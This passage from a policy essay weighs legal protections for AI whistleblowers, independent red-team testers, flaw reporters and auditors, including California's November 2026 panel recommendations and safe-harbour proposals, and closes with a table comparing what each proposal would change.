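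With those changes, the proposal would resemble existing laws in Britain and the EU, and the objections about secrets and security would be much weaker. The risk of error would remain, and whether it is worth accepting depends mainly on whether officials can act on a confidential warning. If a government gained the power to stop a dangerous system, there would be less reason to go to the press.

### California's November 2026 report

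In November 2026 California Governor Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel recommended extending existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Another recommendation would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous.

Protecting contractors and former employees would restore part of what the Legislature cut from SB 53 before passing it. A contractor who runs a red-team test could then take the result to the attorney general and be protected from retaliation. A company can still retaliate against former employees by cancelling their shares or giving them bad references.

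As CalMatters describes it, the recommendation would change only who is protected. An engineer outside the safety team would still not qualify under section 1107.1, the catastrophic-risk threshold would remain, and nobody would gain the right to go to the press. The report covers only catastrophic risk, so its recommendation would not help an employee who fears that a chatbot is harming children.

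The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he does not mention whistleblowers in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Legal immunity and continued access for testers

Whistleblower law does little for researchers who test a public product uninvited, because they have no employer there to retaliate against them. They risk being sued and losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a separate remedy for each risk.

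The proposed legal safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow recognised rules for disclosing flaws. The promise also reduces the risk of prosecution, because access that the owner has permitted is hard to call unauthorised. It binds only the company that makes it, and it protects testers less if that company alone decides who acted in good faith.

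*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts. A developer could let universities or another trusted body vouch for researchers in advance, or let someone independent review suspensions afterwards. Legal immunity would not prevent suspensions. Midjourney, for example, interrupted Reid Southen's tests by banning his accounts, without having to sue him.

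Companies reasonably object that a researcher and a criminal may type identical prompts. An automated system that closes an account after repeated requests for malicious code is often right to do so. Advance registration would help companies recognize established researchers, but it leaves out people without an institution behind them, and a journalist may not want to tell a company that it is being investigated. Independent review after an account is closed would serve those people better, though their tests would stop during the review.

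Developers have been far more willing to offer testers legal protection than to protect their accounts. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some legal protection to people who reported security flaws, though Anthropic and Meta reserved the final say over who had acted in good faith. OpenAI came closest to the proposal by extending its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

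No leading developer appears to have promised independent review of suspensions. Some give researchers free or subsidised use of their models but can withdraw it.

A law could go further than voluntary promises. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 set a precedent for compelling access by giving vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. But it does not guarantee anyone the right to try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

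### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

A promise not to sue does not ensure that a finding reaches the people who need it. In 2023 researchers discovered that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, eventually output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Security researchers have long followed this custom, but it works best when one company can fix the flaw. A method of defeating one chatbot's safeguards may also work on competing chatbots and on products that other businesses have built with the same model.

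*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting AI flaws, so that developers could reproduce and compare them, and rules of conduct for the people who report them. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including unsafe behaviour that is not a security bug, and would legally protect the senders. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer and business that the flaw might affect.

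The centre would give a developer less control over who learns of flaws in its systems. At present a company that receives a report can fix the flaw quietly, as OpenAI did with the Objective-See Foundation's finding, or leave it unfixed. If competitors and customers received the same report, the company would have more reason to act. The centre would also hold working attacks on many AI systems, which would make it a target for thieves, and it would have to decide when to make each flaw public.

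### Conditions for auditors

Auditors who work inside a company face different legal risks from someone testing a model at home, because they see confidential records and other people rely on their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. The safe harbors would cover only auditors who follow established best practices, and would have to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

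Blanket immunity for auditors could leave victims with no one to hold liable. If an auditor skipped half the planned tests, declared a hospital's AI agent safe, and a patient died, the patient's family could not sue the auditor, and the developer would argue that it had reasonably relied on the audit. Conditional immunity would protect only auditors who tested carefully, even if they missed something.

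The condition works only if someone defines best practice. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Their design principles include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a chance for the company to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Until such standards exist, a court would have to decide case by case what a careful audit requires, and auditors could not be sure in advance that they were protected.

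Auditors protected from lawsuits would still depend on companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back, CalMatters reported. California's panel recommended licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Assignment would prevent developers from choosing lenient reviewers, which neither a safe harbour nor a whistleblower law can do.

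The table sets out what each proposal would change.

| Proposal | Limit it would remove | Limit that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 as introduced | Lack of general federal protection for private-sector workers who report AI dangers to officials or managers; contracts that waive such protection | Dismissal for going to the press; possible trade secret claims over dangers that break no law |
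| Deleting "failure to appropriately respond" | The employer's defence that it had already responded | The need for a substantial and specific danger |
| Covering violations of state AI law | Lack of federal protection for reporting them | Weak state rules, or federal law that overrides them |
| Covering outside evaluators | Retaliation by a developer that does not employ them | The developer's freedom not to invite them back |
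| Banning agreements that impede reports | The deterrent effect of broad NDAs on reports to officials | NDAs that forbid disclosure to the press |
| Covering equity, visas and dismissals within 90 days | Uncertain compensation, loss of immigration status and difficulty proving the motive | The cost and delay of a lawsuit |
| Protecting public disclosure under conditions | Dismissal for going to the press after other channels fail or in an emergency | Secrecy of classified information; possible trade secret claims |
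| California's recommendation on contractors and former staff | Their exclusion from section 1107.1 | The catastrophic-risk threshold; no protection for going to the press |
| Legal safe harbour for testers | Claims by the developer over good-faith testing | Account suspension; claims by other companies |
| Independent vetting or review of accounts | Suspension at the company's sole discretion | Lawsuits, unless the company also promises not to sue |
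| Shared reporting of flaws | One developer's control over who learns of a flaw | Delay before the public learns of it |
| Conditional safe harbour for auditors | Liability for careful, good-faith audits | Redaction terms and dependence on the company's goodwill |
| State assignment of auditors | The developer's choice of its own reviewers | Confidentiality of what the auditors see |
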